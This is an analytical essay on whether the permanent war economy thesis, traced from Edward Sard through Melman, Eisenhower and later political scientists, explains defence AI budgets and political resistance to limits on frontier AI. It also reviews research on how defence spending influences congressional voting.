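# Defence demand for AI and the politics of restraint: does the permanent war economy thesis apply?

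## The permanent war economy thesis and the question it raises about AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now regularly buy artificial intelligence (AI), from software that sorts drone footage to chatbots for office workers. Will those purchases make AI politically harder to limit? The question is based on an older argument about arms spending, the permanent war economy thesis. A permanent war economy is one in which large military spending continues in peacetime and counts as a normal purpose of economic activity. According to the thesis, a country that has built such an economy finds it very hard to give up.

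The version of the permanent war economy thesis that matters most for AI is about who gains from military spending. A war or a serious threat leads a government to buy weapons on a large scale. Firms grow to supply them, workers take jobs at those firms, towns come to depend on the payrolls, and officials build careers running the programmes. When the threat recedes, the people who would lose from a cut know who they are, and so do their legislators, while most taxpayers don't notice the small amount each would save. So the spending continues, and it helps maintain support for the next round. The people and places that gain from a policy and act to keep it are its constituency. Spending is self-reinforcing when it strengthens its supporters enough for them to maintain or increase the next round.

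By 1960 the American constituency for military spending was large. *The big hand in your pocket*, a Quaker pamphlet (Wilson, Neely and Longshore, 1960), reported that almost 3.6 million soldiers and civilians worked for federal defence agencies and estimated that the arms industry employed another 3 to 4 million, together 9 to 10 percent of the American labour force. *The Anatomy of the Military-Industrial Complex*, a review in Origins of a 2012 book by the historian Paul Koistinen, reports that Pentagon budgets twenty years after the Cold War were higher than at any point between 1946 and 1992, even without the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

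That is what the thesis predicts, but it is weak evidence on its own. The economy had also grown, and Foster, Holleman and McChesney, who are sympathetic to the thesis, concede in *The U.S. Imperial Triangle and Military Spending* that American military spending was a smaller share of national output in 2007 than in earlier decades. The attacks of September 2001 had given the country a new reason to spend. A large budget is as consistent with a country arming against perceived enemies as with a constituency protecting its income.

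### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest known use of the phrase "permanent war economy" is in a resolution adopted on 5 September 1941, three months before the United States entered the Second World War, by the political committee of the Workers Party, a small American Trotskyist group. In *Sard's Permanent War Economy*, van der Linden (2019), the historian who traced the phrase, thinks the resolution partly reflects the influence of Edward Sard (1913–1999), a Marxist economist who used five different names and kept out of public view all his life.

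Sard turned the phrase into a theory in February 1944, in the first issue of the magazine *Politics*, under the pen name Walter J. Oakes. *Toward a Permanent War Economy?* (Oakes, 1944) defined a war economy by its purpose more than its size. One exists whenever military spending becomes "a legitimate and significant end-purpose of economic activity". Sard expected the United States to spend $10–20 billion a year on war preparations after 1945, because arms orders would hold off unemployment without competing with private business. The midpoint of that range was about 9 percent of the national product he forecast, which matches the pamphlet's figure for the Defense Department's share in 1960. His other forecasts were less accurate. He predicted that a third world war would start in 1960 and that workers' living standards would fall, but by 1957 he was admitting in print that living standards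 had risen.

Later writers often credit the phrase to Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, instead of Sard. On 19 January 1944, Wilson gave a speech to the Army Ordnance Association. He was then executive vice chairman of the War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry, where Sard was editing the production statistics. Wilson proposed that every major company appoint a liaison to the military, with a reserve colonel's commission, and that Congress limit itself to approving the money. He did not use the phrase "permanent war economy". According to Foster and colleagues, he called for a "program of industrial preparedness" that would be "permanent and continuing". He was also not making Sard's argument about unemployment. Haberkern, in *Prophets of the 'Permanent War Economy'*, reads the speech as a plea to keep the wartime arms industry intact after the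 war, because Wilson, like many others, expected to need it against the Soviet Union.

A second Charles E. Wilson adds to the confusion. He had run General Motors before becoming President Dwight Eisenhower's defence secretary, and was known as "Engine Charlie" to distinguish him from the first, "Electric Charlie". Engine Charlie may have made the constituency argument more plainly than anyone else in office. He told a House subcommittee in January 1957 that the trouble with the defence business was that "so many Americans are getting a vested interest in it", and he listed property, jobs, votes, promotions and bigger salaries for scientists. Foster and colleagues quote him adding that a sudden shutdown would leave California in trouble, because so much of the aircraft industry was there.

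Eisenhower raised the same worry in his televised farewell address of 17 January 1961. In the transcript, which the National Archives publishes as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he describes "a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions", which the country had never had before, and says its influence reached "every city, every state house, every office of the Federal government". He asked his listeners to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by what he called the military-industrial complex. According to EBSCO, he had been bothered during his eight years in office by contractors lobbying and advertising for more money, the services competing for more lavish weapons, and members of Congress using military bills to bring bases and jobs home.

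Eisenhower warned about the complex's influence over government but did not call for dismantling it, and in the same passage he called the need for it "imperative". He also gave a less quoted warning that research had become so expensive that government contracts were replacing curiosity as the reason to do it, and that public policy could in turn become captive to a "scientific-technological elite". This was a fair description of research funding in 1961, when the Quaker pamphlet estimated that nearly 84 percent of that year's federal research money would go to national security. Frontier AI has grown mostly on private investment and commercial sales, so the 1961 picture of scientists living off the defence budget needs adjusting before it is applied to AI.

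Sard returned to the theory in a series of articles in 1951, which van der Linden notes came out as a book in 1970. Four years later Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, published a book called *The Permanent War Economy*. In one chapter, *How the Military Economy Works*, Melman (1974) argued that military production drains civilian industry while its managers keep enlarging it. People with very different politics from Sard's have since taken up the idea. Duncan and Coyne, in *The Origins of the Permanent War Economy*, reject what they call Marxist and Keynesian dogma and blame the labour, industry and military lobbies instead.

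Sard's own reason for the spending hardly applies to AI, because no government puts anything close to 9 percent of national output into military AI, and software does not employ millions of people. Engine Charlie's vested interest might still apply, since it can form around a much smaller sum.

### Defence AI, frontier AI and restraint

Defence AI means the AI systems and services that armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies buy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. The two overlap when, for example, a defence ministry pays for its staff to use a leading chatbot. A program that only picks out vehicles in aerial photographs is defence AI but not frontier AI. A law firm's use of a frontier model to draft contracts falls outside defence AI.

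Restraint here means any deliberate limit on frontier AI, whether a slowdown, regulation or an export restriction. A slowdown halts or delays the building of more capable models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. Regulation sets rules on how companies develop or sell AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Export restrictions include the American rule of October 2022 that companies need a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.

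### How the Pentagon buys things

Congress authorises and funds defence spending through separate laws. The armed services committees of the House and Senate draft the first, the National Defense Authorization Act, each year after the president sends a budget request. The version for fiscal year 2025 authorised $883.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the act sets defence policy and recommends amounts but provides no budget authority, the legal power to commit money. That comes from appropriations acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the appropriations process traces this rule to the Constitution, which forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law.

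The authorisation act still matters a great deal for AI policy. It sets restrictions as well as amounts, and by 2025 Congress had passed one for 64 fiscal years in a row. A measure that could never pass alone therefore has a decent chance if its sponsors can attach it to the act.

Once Congress has appropriated the money, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) signs contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) puts federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 at over $750 billion, about 60 percent of it by the department. A firm that contracts directly with the department is a prime contractor, and it usually passes parts of the work to subcontractors. An AI company can therefore sell to the military through another contractor, without a military contract of its own.

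The contract values reported in headlines are often not the amounts the department pays. Much of its buying goes through arrangements that fix the terms first and leave the quantity for later. The most common is the indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity contract, which the Congressional Research Service's *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity Contracts* (2024) describes in detail. The government agrees to buy a guaranteed minimum, which may be small, and may order more up to a stated limit, the contract ceiling. Only the individual orders commit money, known as obligated funds. Suppose the department signs a contract with a ceiling of $100 million and a guaranteed minimum of $1 million, then places orders worth $6 million in the first year. The press release will give the $100 million figure, but the company can count on only $6 million. Its executives may still lobby with the larger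 figure in mind, since the hope of future orders also creates a vested interest.

The federal contract database also omits "other transaction" agreements, which are looser deals outside the normal purchasing rules. The department often uses them for prototypes, including AI ones, so a count of defence AI based on contract data alone will be too low.

Suppliers can become entrenched without political support. When an agency gives a whole contract of this kind to one supplier, it risks what procurement officials call vendor lock, where it can no longer easily switch to a competitor. In 2017, government auditors reviewed 18 such single-supplier defence contracts and found that the department had awarded ten of them without competition. An office that has built its daily work around one company's software may keep paying for it even if no legislator takes an interest.

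AI differs most from earlier military goods in who else can buy it. In the military economy that Melman described, the government "is the only legal purchaser of the product". This is a slight overstatement, since American firms also sell arms to foreign governments, though Washington brokers those sales. A company that builds missile submarines has no other customer if the navy stops ordering, and its workers and the members of Congress who represent them know this. The maker of a chatbot has millions of customers besides the Pentagon, so losing the Pentagon might hurt the company but would not put it out of business. On this point the AI industry looks like a poor candidate for a permanent war economy, unless defence customers bring its firms something besides revenue, such as a reputation in Washington for being indispensable to the country.

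### Two claims that people run together

Worries about defence money in AI tend to mix two claims. The budget claim is that defence spending on AI, once established, will be hard to cut. The restraint claim is that the people who gain from that spending will block limits on frontier AI. The traditional thesis supports only the budget claim. Sard, Melman and Engine Charlie were explaining why military spending persists, not why a government might fail to regulate a civilian product whose makers also sell to the army. Eisenhower came closer to the restraint claim, since he feared influence over policy in general, but he gave a warning rather than an explanation.

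Regulation shows why the restraint claim does not follow from the budget claim. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A contractor whose sales are all military therefore loses nothing under the Act, and could defend the defence AI budget without opposing the law. The defence constituency may even support export restrictions, because defence officials do not want rival armies to have the best chips. When Washington closes the Chinese market, chip makers lose commercial sales, but a firm that sells only to its own government loses no revenue.

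The two claims are closest in the case of a slowdown. If a defence ministry plans to buy next year's models, a halt in building them would disrupt those plans, and its officials and suppliers would have the same reason to object. The ministry could still buy existing models under its current contracts.

The restraint claim could also be true even if the budget claim is false. A company with a few small defence contracts can still tell legislators that limits on AI would let China take the lead. If that persuades them, it is probably because they fear China, however many defence jobs their districts have. Cancelling the contracts would then change very little.

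The budget claim and the restraint claim need different evidence. The budget claim depends on whether governments commit the money, renew it, and keep paying when somebody tries to stop the spending. Testing the restraint claim requires looking at disputes over specific limits to find out who opposed each limit, whether they had defence money, and whether they would have opposed it without that money. The last question is hard to answer because AI companies have large commercial reasons to resist limits, and a company with both military and civilian customers will lobby in much the same way whichever of them it has in mind.

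## How military demand is supposed to sustain itself

Writers who believe that military spending sustains itself disagree about why. Sard thought capitalism needed the spending to prevent mass unemployment. Melman attributed it to the ambitions of the officials who manage it, while Duncan and Coyne attributed it to groups that use the government to enrich themselves. The disagreement matters for AI because only some of these mechanisms could apply to it.

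### Spending to prevent a slump

Sard started from the Marxist premise that employers keep part of the value their workers produce. He argued that in a mature economy these profits pile up until owners can no longer invest them all without causing a depression. No owner will choose to earn less, so the state has to take the excess out of circulation by spending it on something that nobody will sell. In the 1944 article he signed Oakes, Sard suggested that pyramids had served this purpose in ancient Egypt and monasteries in feudal Europe.

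Public works could serve the same purpose, and under the New Deal they partly had. But Sard noticed that business opposition grew along with the programme, because government projects took up opportunities that private firms wanted, whereas tanks don't compete with any firm's products. He also saw a statistical advantage in military spending, since officials had counted people on relief projects as unemployed but counted soldiers and munitions workers as employed.

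He expected national income to average about $135 billion a year after the war, in 1943 prices, with $20–25 billion of capital that private firms would have no use for. War outlays averaging $15 billion would absorb most of it. The military value of the purchases would hardly affect total outlays unless another world war broke out within five years, because the government would spend whatever the desired level of employment required. One of his examples was a December 1943 Senate bill to stockpile enough metal for a three-year war. The copper alone might have come to 4.5 million tons, nearly as much as American mines had produced in the 1930s.

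Seven years later Sard checked the theory against the record under another pen name, Vance. In *The Permanent War Economy*, Vance (1951) calculated that direct war outlays had fallen from 45 percent of net national product in 1944 to 4.6 percent in 1948, still about three times the share in 1939. He had also concluded that outlays needed to reach roughly 10 percent to prop up the economy. To get to 9.8 percent for 1948, he added what he called indirect war outlays, such as foreign aid and the atomic energy programme. More than half of these indirect outlays were veterans' benefits.

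Even with that addition, the figures fit the theory badly. Between 1944 and 1948 total war outlays fell by about 36 percentage points of national product, while unemployment rose only from 1.0 to 3.3 percent of the labour force. Civilian demand must have replaced nearly all of the lost war spending. The timing also fits badly. Unemployment averaged 2.1 million in 1948 and almost 3.9 million in the first half of 1950, yet direct war outlays rose only from $11.2 billion in 1948 to $12.8 billion in 1949. They jumped only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By September unemployment was down to about two million, which supports Sard's claim that arms orders create jobs but doesn't show that the government placed the orders for that reason.

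### Managers who want more to manage

Melman, whose explanation doesn't depend on a surplus, thought of the Pentagon as the head office of an enormous firm, run by what he called state managers. He argued that all managers try to extend what they control, and that these were unusually able to do so because they received fresh capital from taxpayers every year. In 1939 the War and Navy Departments received 35 cents for every dollar that American corporations had available from retained profits and depreciation. By 1971 the Defense Department received $1.06.

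Melman described two ways the managers protected the system. One was to time contracts so that, for more than a decade, the department gave the major firms new projects as their old ones wound down, a pattern he thought too regular for chance or open competition to explain. The other was to prevent any planning for peace. In 1964 Senator George McGovern and thirty other senators proposed a National Economic Conversion Commission to prepare the country to move factories and workers from military to civilian production. Melman says the White House and senior Pentagon officers killed the bill, so workers went on depending on the Pentagon for their jobs.

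In his account, workers and towns became allies of the system along the way. Military industry paid more than civilian industry for the same job, which encouraged loyalty. When a Pentagon critic came to speak about the Vietnam War at a California aerospace plant, supporters of the war handed out stickers that read "Don't Knock the War that Feeds You".

The conversion bill is good evidence that officials opposed planning for cuts, but Melman could only infer their motive, as he acknowledges with the word "apparently". His theory alone also doesn't explain why defence gets a trillion dollars when most agencies never do, since every agency has managers who want more to manage. Melman's answer is that the defence budget came first because a broad consensus held that the country needed it. But that explanation relies on the fear of foreign enemies, which his theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

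Melman took the contract pattern from the political scientist James Kurth, who had named it the follow-on imperative. When a big production line is about to fall idle, its owner gets a new order. Kurth added a bail-out imperative for firms in financial trouble. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) compared these ideas with strategic, bureaucratic and democratic explanations of the major weapons decisions under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The two imperatives explained many of the decisions, but did not easily explain MIRV, the programme to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Strategy and bureaucratic interest seemed more plausible explanations for that decision. Kurth concluded that no single theory covered the whole process.

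The follow-on pattern could also have an innocent explanation. A government that expects to need bombers for decades has good reason to keep experienced factories open, and it would place orders at much the same times as a government rescuing its contractors.

### Groups that live off the monopoly

Duncan and Coyne accept that the United States has a permanent war economy but reject Sard's explanation for it. *The Origins of the Permanent War Economy* starts from the federal government's monopoly on national defence. A monopoly creates rents, or income above what a competitive market would pay. Unions, arms firms and the armed services each sought a share, and the Depression and the Second World War gave them the opportunity by leading the government to intervene in the economy on a huge scale.

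This changes the remedy. Sard wanted an independent labour party, while Duncan and Coyne want tighter limits on what government may do.

Duncan and Coyne, in *The Overlooked Costs of the Permanent War Economy*, argue that a firm in an ordinary market loses money and stops when it makes too much of something, but the Pentagon has no such signal, so nobody finds out when it has bought too much. They also argue that each purchase opens up further things to sell, which multiplies the interests involved. In their example, the armed forces first wanted drones so that pilots would not have to risk their lives over enemy territory. Manufacturers then looked for other buyers and promoted drones for border patrol, policing, firefighting and farming. A second set of companies grew up to provide training and support, and both sets lobbied for contracts.

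The drone story supports their point about lobbying better than their point about waste, because a fire department that buys a drone may simply find it useful. The story also shows that a product with many uses can outlast its first military purpose, and AI has more uses than drones.

Officials can also defend spending without naming an enemy. *Economizing Defense* (Duncan, 2013) notes that the government justifies peacetime readiness either by foreign threats or by the need to protect the industrial base, meaning the firms and skills that a future war would require. The industrial base argument works just as well after the threat has gone, and may even work better, since that is when the firms are most likely to close.

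### Why the few beat the many

Duncan and Coyne's account relies on an idea that the economist Mancur Olson set out in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Suppose a useless $100 million programme costs each American household about 80 cents a year and employs 500 people at one factory. The households don't notice, and even one that did would have no reason to campaign against the programme, because it would save the same 80 cents if others campaigned instead. The 500 workers and their employer can organise easily, and each has a great deal to lose.

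Reilly (2024), in *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs*, applies this reasoning to prices. Between 1947 and 2020 the price index for American defence rose 1.3 times as much as prices in the whole economy. Reilly attributes the rise to legislators, officials and contractors who each gain from protecting a programme while the cost falls on everyone. Reilly also reports a different explanation from Borge and co-authors, who studied the same trend in Norway and traced most of it to rising productivity in manufacturing, which makes any activity that improves more slowly look expensive by comparison. During the Korean War, American defence prices fell by almost 6 percent relative to other prices, even though the surge in spending should have created excellent opportunities for rents.

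Olson explains who will organise but not who will get a hearing. Students of defence explain that with the iron triangle of congressional committees, the Pentagon and contractors. A committee member votes for a programme, the service that runs it places the contract, and the contractor provides jobs in the member's district and money for the next campaign. In *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, Adams (1981) studied eight of the most powerful contractors, including Boeing and Northrop, and traced how they used Washington offices, campaign contributions, seats on federal advisory committees and the hiring of former officials to gain influence. Adams thought stricter disclosure rules would curb some of this power. *The Revolving Door and the Entrenchment of the Permanent War Economy* (2015) is more pessimistic about the movement of people between government and contractors. It argues that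 the bad incentives come from the structure of the military sector, so more oversight won't remove them.

Political scientists call this general pattern policy feedback. A policy gives people money, jobs and expectations, and those people become a political force that did not exist before. The standard example is American pensioners, who became a powerful voting bloc partly because Social Security gave them the income to take part in politics and a benefit to protect. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* makes a similar argument about arms. It argues that for most of American history, conscription and higher taxes held back wars because the public felt the burden, but that the large arms industry that came out of the Second World War created interests that worked against this restraint. Her dissertation, *The Welfare-Warfare State*, identifies those interests as the defence firms,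 the Defense Department's own staff and key members of Congress.

Feedback can also reduce support for a policy as it grows. A programme that runs over budget or hurts bystanders creates opponents as well as supporters. The theory does not predict which effect will be larger for a given programme.

### The rival explanation: enemies

The simplest alternative is that countries arm because they feel threatened. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, calls the rise of a standing arms industry "more or less unavoidable" for a country that meant to lead the non-communist world. It attributes this rise to the Cold War, the decision to contain Soviet power and the invasion of South Korea. Sard's own table shows a sudden jump after June 1950, which fits this account better than his. Some Marxists have leaned the same way. According to *The monetary and the military*,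 an essay on the British socialist Michael Kidron, his version of the theory gave more weight to rivalry between states than to domestic interests.

The theories make different predictions about military spending when an enemy disappears. If threats drive spending, the budget should shrink within a few years as old contracts run out, and grow again when a new enemy appears. On Sard's account, the outcome depends on the job market, so spending could safely fall in a boom. Melman would expect the managers to find new missions. Kurth's follow-on imperative is about individual factories, so total spending might drop while plants running out of work still received new orders. Duncan and Coyne draw on the economist Robert Higgs, who argued that government grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back afterwards. They would expect the budget to settle above its pre-crisis level.

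In Duncan and Coyne's figures, American defence spending rises from just over $100 billion in 1948 to more than $400 billion in the early 1950s, in 2010 prices, and never falls below $350 billion afterwards. But the Soviet Union existed for about forty of those sixty years, so a foreign threat could explain much of that spending. Their argument is stronger for the years after 2001. Spending on nuclear weapons rose 21 percent in the following decade, although neither Iraq nor Afghanistan could build one. A defender of the threat explanation would reply that Russia and China had many.

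Threats are also hard to measure independently of the people who profit from them. Contractors pay for research on what the enemy might do, and officials with budgets to protect decide which dangers to emphasise. Duncan and Coyne look to the insurance market for a neutral measure. Spending on homeland security rose by about 240 percent in the ten years after the September 2001 attacks, yet by 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. That implies insurers put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000. Their estimate deserves some weight because they had their own money at stake. But the federal government had agreed to share their losses, and the extra spending may have been part of the reason the risk was low in 2009.

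### A small model

A small model, invented here for illustration, helps to separate spending that merely lasts from spending that sustains itself. Suppose the original need for a programme has gone, and each year its beneficiaries manage to defend a share *r* of the previous year's budget. If the budget starts at *B*, after *n* years it is

*B* × *r*ⁿ

With *r* at 0.9, a $10 billion-a-year programme still receives $5.9 billion a year after five years, compared with $0.3 billion if *r* is 0.5. At 0.9, the annual budget takes 22 years to fall below $1 billion, and over that time taxpayers spend about $81 billion on a programme nobody needs.

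Even so, a programme with *r* at 0.9 is in decline. Spending is self-reinforcing in the strict sense only when *r* is 1 or more, because its supporters can then hold or raise the budget with no new reason to spend. Below 1, spending persists for a time, which is easy to mistake for self-reinforcement over the length of a political career.

They are even easier to confuse when new needs keep arriving. If new needs add $1 billion of spending every year and *r* stays at 0.9, the beneficiaries of a $10 billion budget defend $9 billion of it, and the total stays at $10 billion indefinitely. A programme with *r* at 1 and no new needs would have the same budget. So a high budget decades after a war cannot show which theory is right unless we also know how much of it met a new need.

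*r* also need not stay the same as a programme grows. A bigger programme has more defenders, and feedback theory implies that a programme may have to reach a certain size before it can sustain itself. Suppose *r* is 0.8 for programmes under $5 billion and 1 for larger ones. A $4 billion programme would then shrink to $1.3 billion in five years, while a $6 billion programme would stay the same size. A young and fairly small line of spending, such as defence AI, could be below such a threshold today and above it after a few more years of growth. The model doesn't show whether a threshold exists or where it would be.

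### From defending a budget to blocking a limit

So far the theories concern the budget claim. To support the restraint claim as well, the people who gain from defence AI need both a reason to block limits on frontier AI and the power to do it. Between them, the theories suggest five conditions:

1. The suppliers depend on defence income.
2. A small group receives most of the gains.
3. That group has access to the people who decide.
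4. The proposed limit would hurt it.
5. No stronger group wants the limit.

The idea that contractors' dependence on the military helps sustain demand comes from Melman and Kurth. A frontier AI company with mostly civilian customers doesn't depend on the military in this way, but vendor lock could make the military depend on the company. Officers would then have reason to protect a company that could manage without them. Melman's state managers would behave this way, so they are a better guide to AI than his contractors, who needed the Pentagon to survive.

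The argument about concentrated gains comes from Olson, and its force here depends on where the money goes. Reilly cites work by the political scientist James Lindsay, who found that members of Congress fought hardest for local interests over military bases, and less over weapons systems. A base is in one place, and the people who work there can vote there. Software is even less tied to one place than weapons systems are. The gains from defence AI probably go to shareholders and highly paid staff in a few cities, so companies have a reason to lobby, but few legislators have a reason to listen on behalf of their voters.

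The iron triangle of contractors, defence officials and legislators gives companies access to government. A company might value a small defence contract mostly for this access. The contract pays little, but it gives executives regular meetings with officials who may later advise on a law that affects the company's whole business. If so, defence money would matter far beyond its share of revenue. But large companies have other ways to get meetings, so a contractor's connections don't prove that they came from the contract.

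The older writers never had to ask whether restraint would harm suppliers, because a cut in the arms budget does so by definition. A limit on frontier AI may not harm its suppliers, and a few might even welcome one. An established contractor that already meets strict security rules could gain from a licensing law that its smaller rivals would struggle to comply with. By Olson's logic, the concentrated interest would then be on the side of regulation.

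It is also less certain for AI than it was for arms that no stronger opponent exists. Taxpayers in general would have gained from a smaller arms budget, but they are the classic case of a group too large to organise. Some limits on AI would have the support of organised groups with a lot to gain, such as unions whose members expect to lose work or, for export restrictions, the armed forces themselves.

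The five conditions are useful mainly because they may not hold, which makes the thesis testable. If a limit fails in a legislature where the suppliers earned almost nothing from defence, something other than a war economy probably stopped it. If all five conditions hold and the limit still passes, that casts serious doubt on the thesis. If all five hold and the limit fails, the evidence for the thesis is weaker than it may appear, because commercial interest or fear of China could also have stopped the bill.

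Theory can't establish the size of *r*, either for defence budgets in general or for defence AI. For conventional arms, legislators' voting records and past budget cuts give some idea of it. Nor can theory establish whether an officer who relies on a model, and so has a stake in keeping the service, would also make any political effort to keep the model's maker free of safety rules.

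## Do defence dollars change how legislators vote?

If military spending builds a constituency that defends it, members of Congress whose districts receive a lot of the money should vote for more of it. Political scientists can test this because Congress publishes members' votes and the government publishes where much of its money goes.

Members of Congress clearly protect defence projects in their own districts. Robert Leggett, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was known for wanting to cut military spending, yet he lobbied hard for a naval shipyard and an air force base in his area. With 8,000 people working on a submarine, he said, he had to be "picky and choosy about what I try to terminate". Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, used this example to ask whether those jobs would also lead a member to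 support Pentagon policies unrelated to the submarine.

By 1981 several researchers had looked for this wider effect and found little of it. Ray reports that senators from states with an unusually large share of defence work were slightly more likely to be hawks, but the correlations were small, and party and ideology may have mattered more. Tests on the House also gave little support. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer later used data that earlier researchers had lacked, on how defence subcontracts were spread across congressional districts. He concluded that it was oversimplified and mostly wrong to believe, as many people do, that Congress picks weapons and the Pentagon picks contractors according to where the jobs will go.

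### Measuring reliance

In *Perpetuating the US Military Economy*, the introduction to *The American Warfare State*, Thorpe argues that earlier researchers measured the wrong thing. She says they treated a defence dollar as equally important wherever it landed, although a plant with 2,000 workers is a minor employer in Los Angeles and might support a whole town elsewhere. She adds that they mostly counted bases, airfields and naval yards, left out private firms such as Lockheed Martin because data on those were hard to get, and had no reliable figures for subcontracts, where most defence funds eventually go.

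Thorpe mapped the locations of the leading arms firms and used the federal contract database to trace the money to subcontractors. In an interview with UW Today (*Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, 2014), she said that the legislators who most consistently supported military spending and war came disproportionately from areas that rely unusually heavily on defence money, which tend to be remote and have few other industries. Their legislators gain from defence spending whatever is happening abroad, which she thinks helps explain why weapons production lines survived the end of the Cold War.

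Thorpe's evidence on votes comes from the House between 1993 and 1998. *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes* lists 34 votes, mostly on amendments to cut the defence budget or a particular weapon. Thorpe scored each member from 0 to 1 by how often they took the pro-spending side. Republicans averaged 0.88 and Democrats 0.41 (*Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics*). Republicans therefore had little room to become more supportive, so any effect of local reliance on defence spending had to come largely from Democrats.

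Thorpe measures a district's reliance on defence by multiplying its number of defence facilities by a "low density" score, on the reasoning that thinly populated places have less diverse economies. The figures in her appendices imply that this score is the density of the most crowded district in the country, about 196,600 people per square mile, minus the density of the district in question, so nearly every district outside the biggest cities scores close to the maximum. Using the densities she lists for 2005–06, a defence plant in Wyoming counts for only about 1.5 percent more than one in Silicon Valley. The measure therefore separates crowded city districts from the rest of the country much better than it separates a company town from a prosperous suburb, and members from crowded cities may have other reasons to vote against the Pentagon.

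Thorpe's *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts* seems to use a better measure. The order of its list matches population density divided by the number of defence facilities, which puts Alaska, Nevada and Wyoming at the top. It names 83 districts, a little under a fifth of the House, and 29 of them had Democratic members. The list includes the Virginia suburbs next to Washington, with 47 facilities, and a California district covering part of Silicon Valley, with ten, though both places have plenty of other employers. Counting facilities also gives a sales office the same weight as an aircraft factory.

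Defence money is geographically concentrated. Rundquist and Carsey report in *Congress and Defense Spending* that ten states have received 75 percent of defence contracts and expenditures since the Second World War. Thorpe's *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics* summarises contract data in which the median district received no prime contract money, while one district received $17.6 billion. Subcontracts are spread more widely, but the median district still had only one.

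### Hawks attract contracts too

Even a perfect measure of a district's reliance on defence spending would not by itself show whether the money changes votes. If members from reliant districts vote for more military spending, the money may have influenced them. But a member who already favoured a strong military may have won a seat on a defence committee and brought the contracts home. Or the district may have been a military town for a century, with many veterans who elect hawks and would do so without any new contracts. A simple comparison between districts cannot distinguish these cases.

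There is decent evidence that hawks attract money. In *Partisan Representation in Congress and the Geographic Distribution of Federal Funds*, Albouy (2009) followed federal spending in the states from 1980 to 2003. He compared each state with itself as its delegation changed, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as a deep harbour. He also compared states where a Republican had narrowly won with states where a Democrat had. Such states are probably much alike, so the winner's party is the likely reason for any later difference in their defence money. States with all-Republican delegations received considerably more for defence, though the estimates are imprecise.

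*All Politics is Local*, a working paper on federal procurement, finds that firms get their greatest political advantage in winning contracts from local politicians, who seem to help in order to increase employment and their own chances of re-election. On military construction, researchers disagree partly because they use different data. A 2016 analysis by Berry and Fowler used figures for money spent and found no link between committee seats and local projects. *Spending vs Funding in Budget Research* used the underlying appropriations instead and found strong political influence. Money can take years to arrive after Congress votes for it, so the older null results may be unreliable too.

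Politics had little to do with where the arms industry grew during the Second World War. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) studied $196 billion of supply contracts from June 1940 to June 1945 and tested whether states more likely to decide the 1944 presidential election received more of them. They found at best a weak relationship. Contracts did not surge as the election approached, and they had no significant link to seats on military or appropriations committees. Manufacturing capacity from before the war explains over 60 percent of the differences between states.

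This slightly supports Thorpe's argument. If arms plants went to places that already had factories, hawkish members were not needed to attract them, and any later link between plants and votes is more likely to reflect the money's influence on members. But Rhode and colleagues point out that a government fighting for survival may behave unusually well, and business executives ran the agencies that placed the orders. Much defence work also moved later from the old manufacturing cities to the South and West.

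### What members have to gain

Defence money can change how a member votes only if the member expects some reward for protecting it. For a long time the data suggested there was hardly any electoral reward. Levitt and Snyder (1995), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, argued that the raw figures were misleading because members who expect a close race work harder to bring money home. High spending then goes along with close races, which makes the money look ineffective even if it is winning them votes.

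They got around this by using federal spending in the rest of the state as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a district's federal spending but doesn't depend on how worried its member is about losing. Governors and senators raise spending across a whole state, so a district tends to receive more when its neighbours do, but one member's fear of losing should hardly affect what the neighbours get. Using only the part of each district's spending that could be predicted from spending elsewhere in the state, they estimated that an extra $100 per resident gains a member as much as 2 percent of the popular vote. In a district of 570,000 people, about the average in the 1990s, the extra spending would total $57 million.

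The estimate is not specific to defence, because it covers all federal spending except transfers such as pensions, which seemed to win no votes. It may also be somewhat too high, because people commute, and a contract in the next district can make voters happier in this one. Rhode and colleagues, using opinion polls from the 1930s and 1940s, found that military spending in a state did little to increase Roosevelt's support there.

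Levitt and Snyder's result makes Leggett's behaviour sensible, but it doesn't show that defence money makes legislators more hawkish. Voters can reward a member for the local shipyard without noticing a vote against the total defence budget, so Leggett could take credit for the submarine and still vote to cut defence spending elsewhere.

### Opinion and money in 1981

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied votes on total defence spending. He used three House votes on the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982, held in late 1981 after President Ronald Reagan had taken office promising a military build-up. Members voted on an amendment to cut weapons buying and research by 2 percent, then on the bill, and finally on the compromise with the Senate. Bartels estimated how much each member wanted to spend from that member's pattern of votes. He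 then compared these estimates with a 1980 survey in 108 districts, which asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing to greatly increasing defence spending.

The average answer favoured an increase in defence spending in 107 of the 108 districts. For each extra point on the scale, members wanted almost $13 billion more. Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the appropriation. Members with safe seats responded about as much as members who had barely won.

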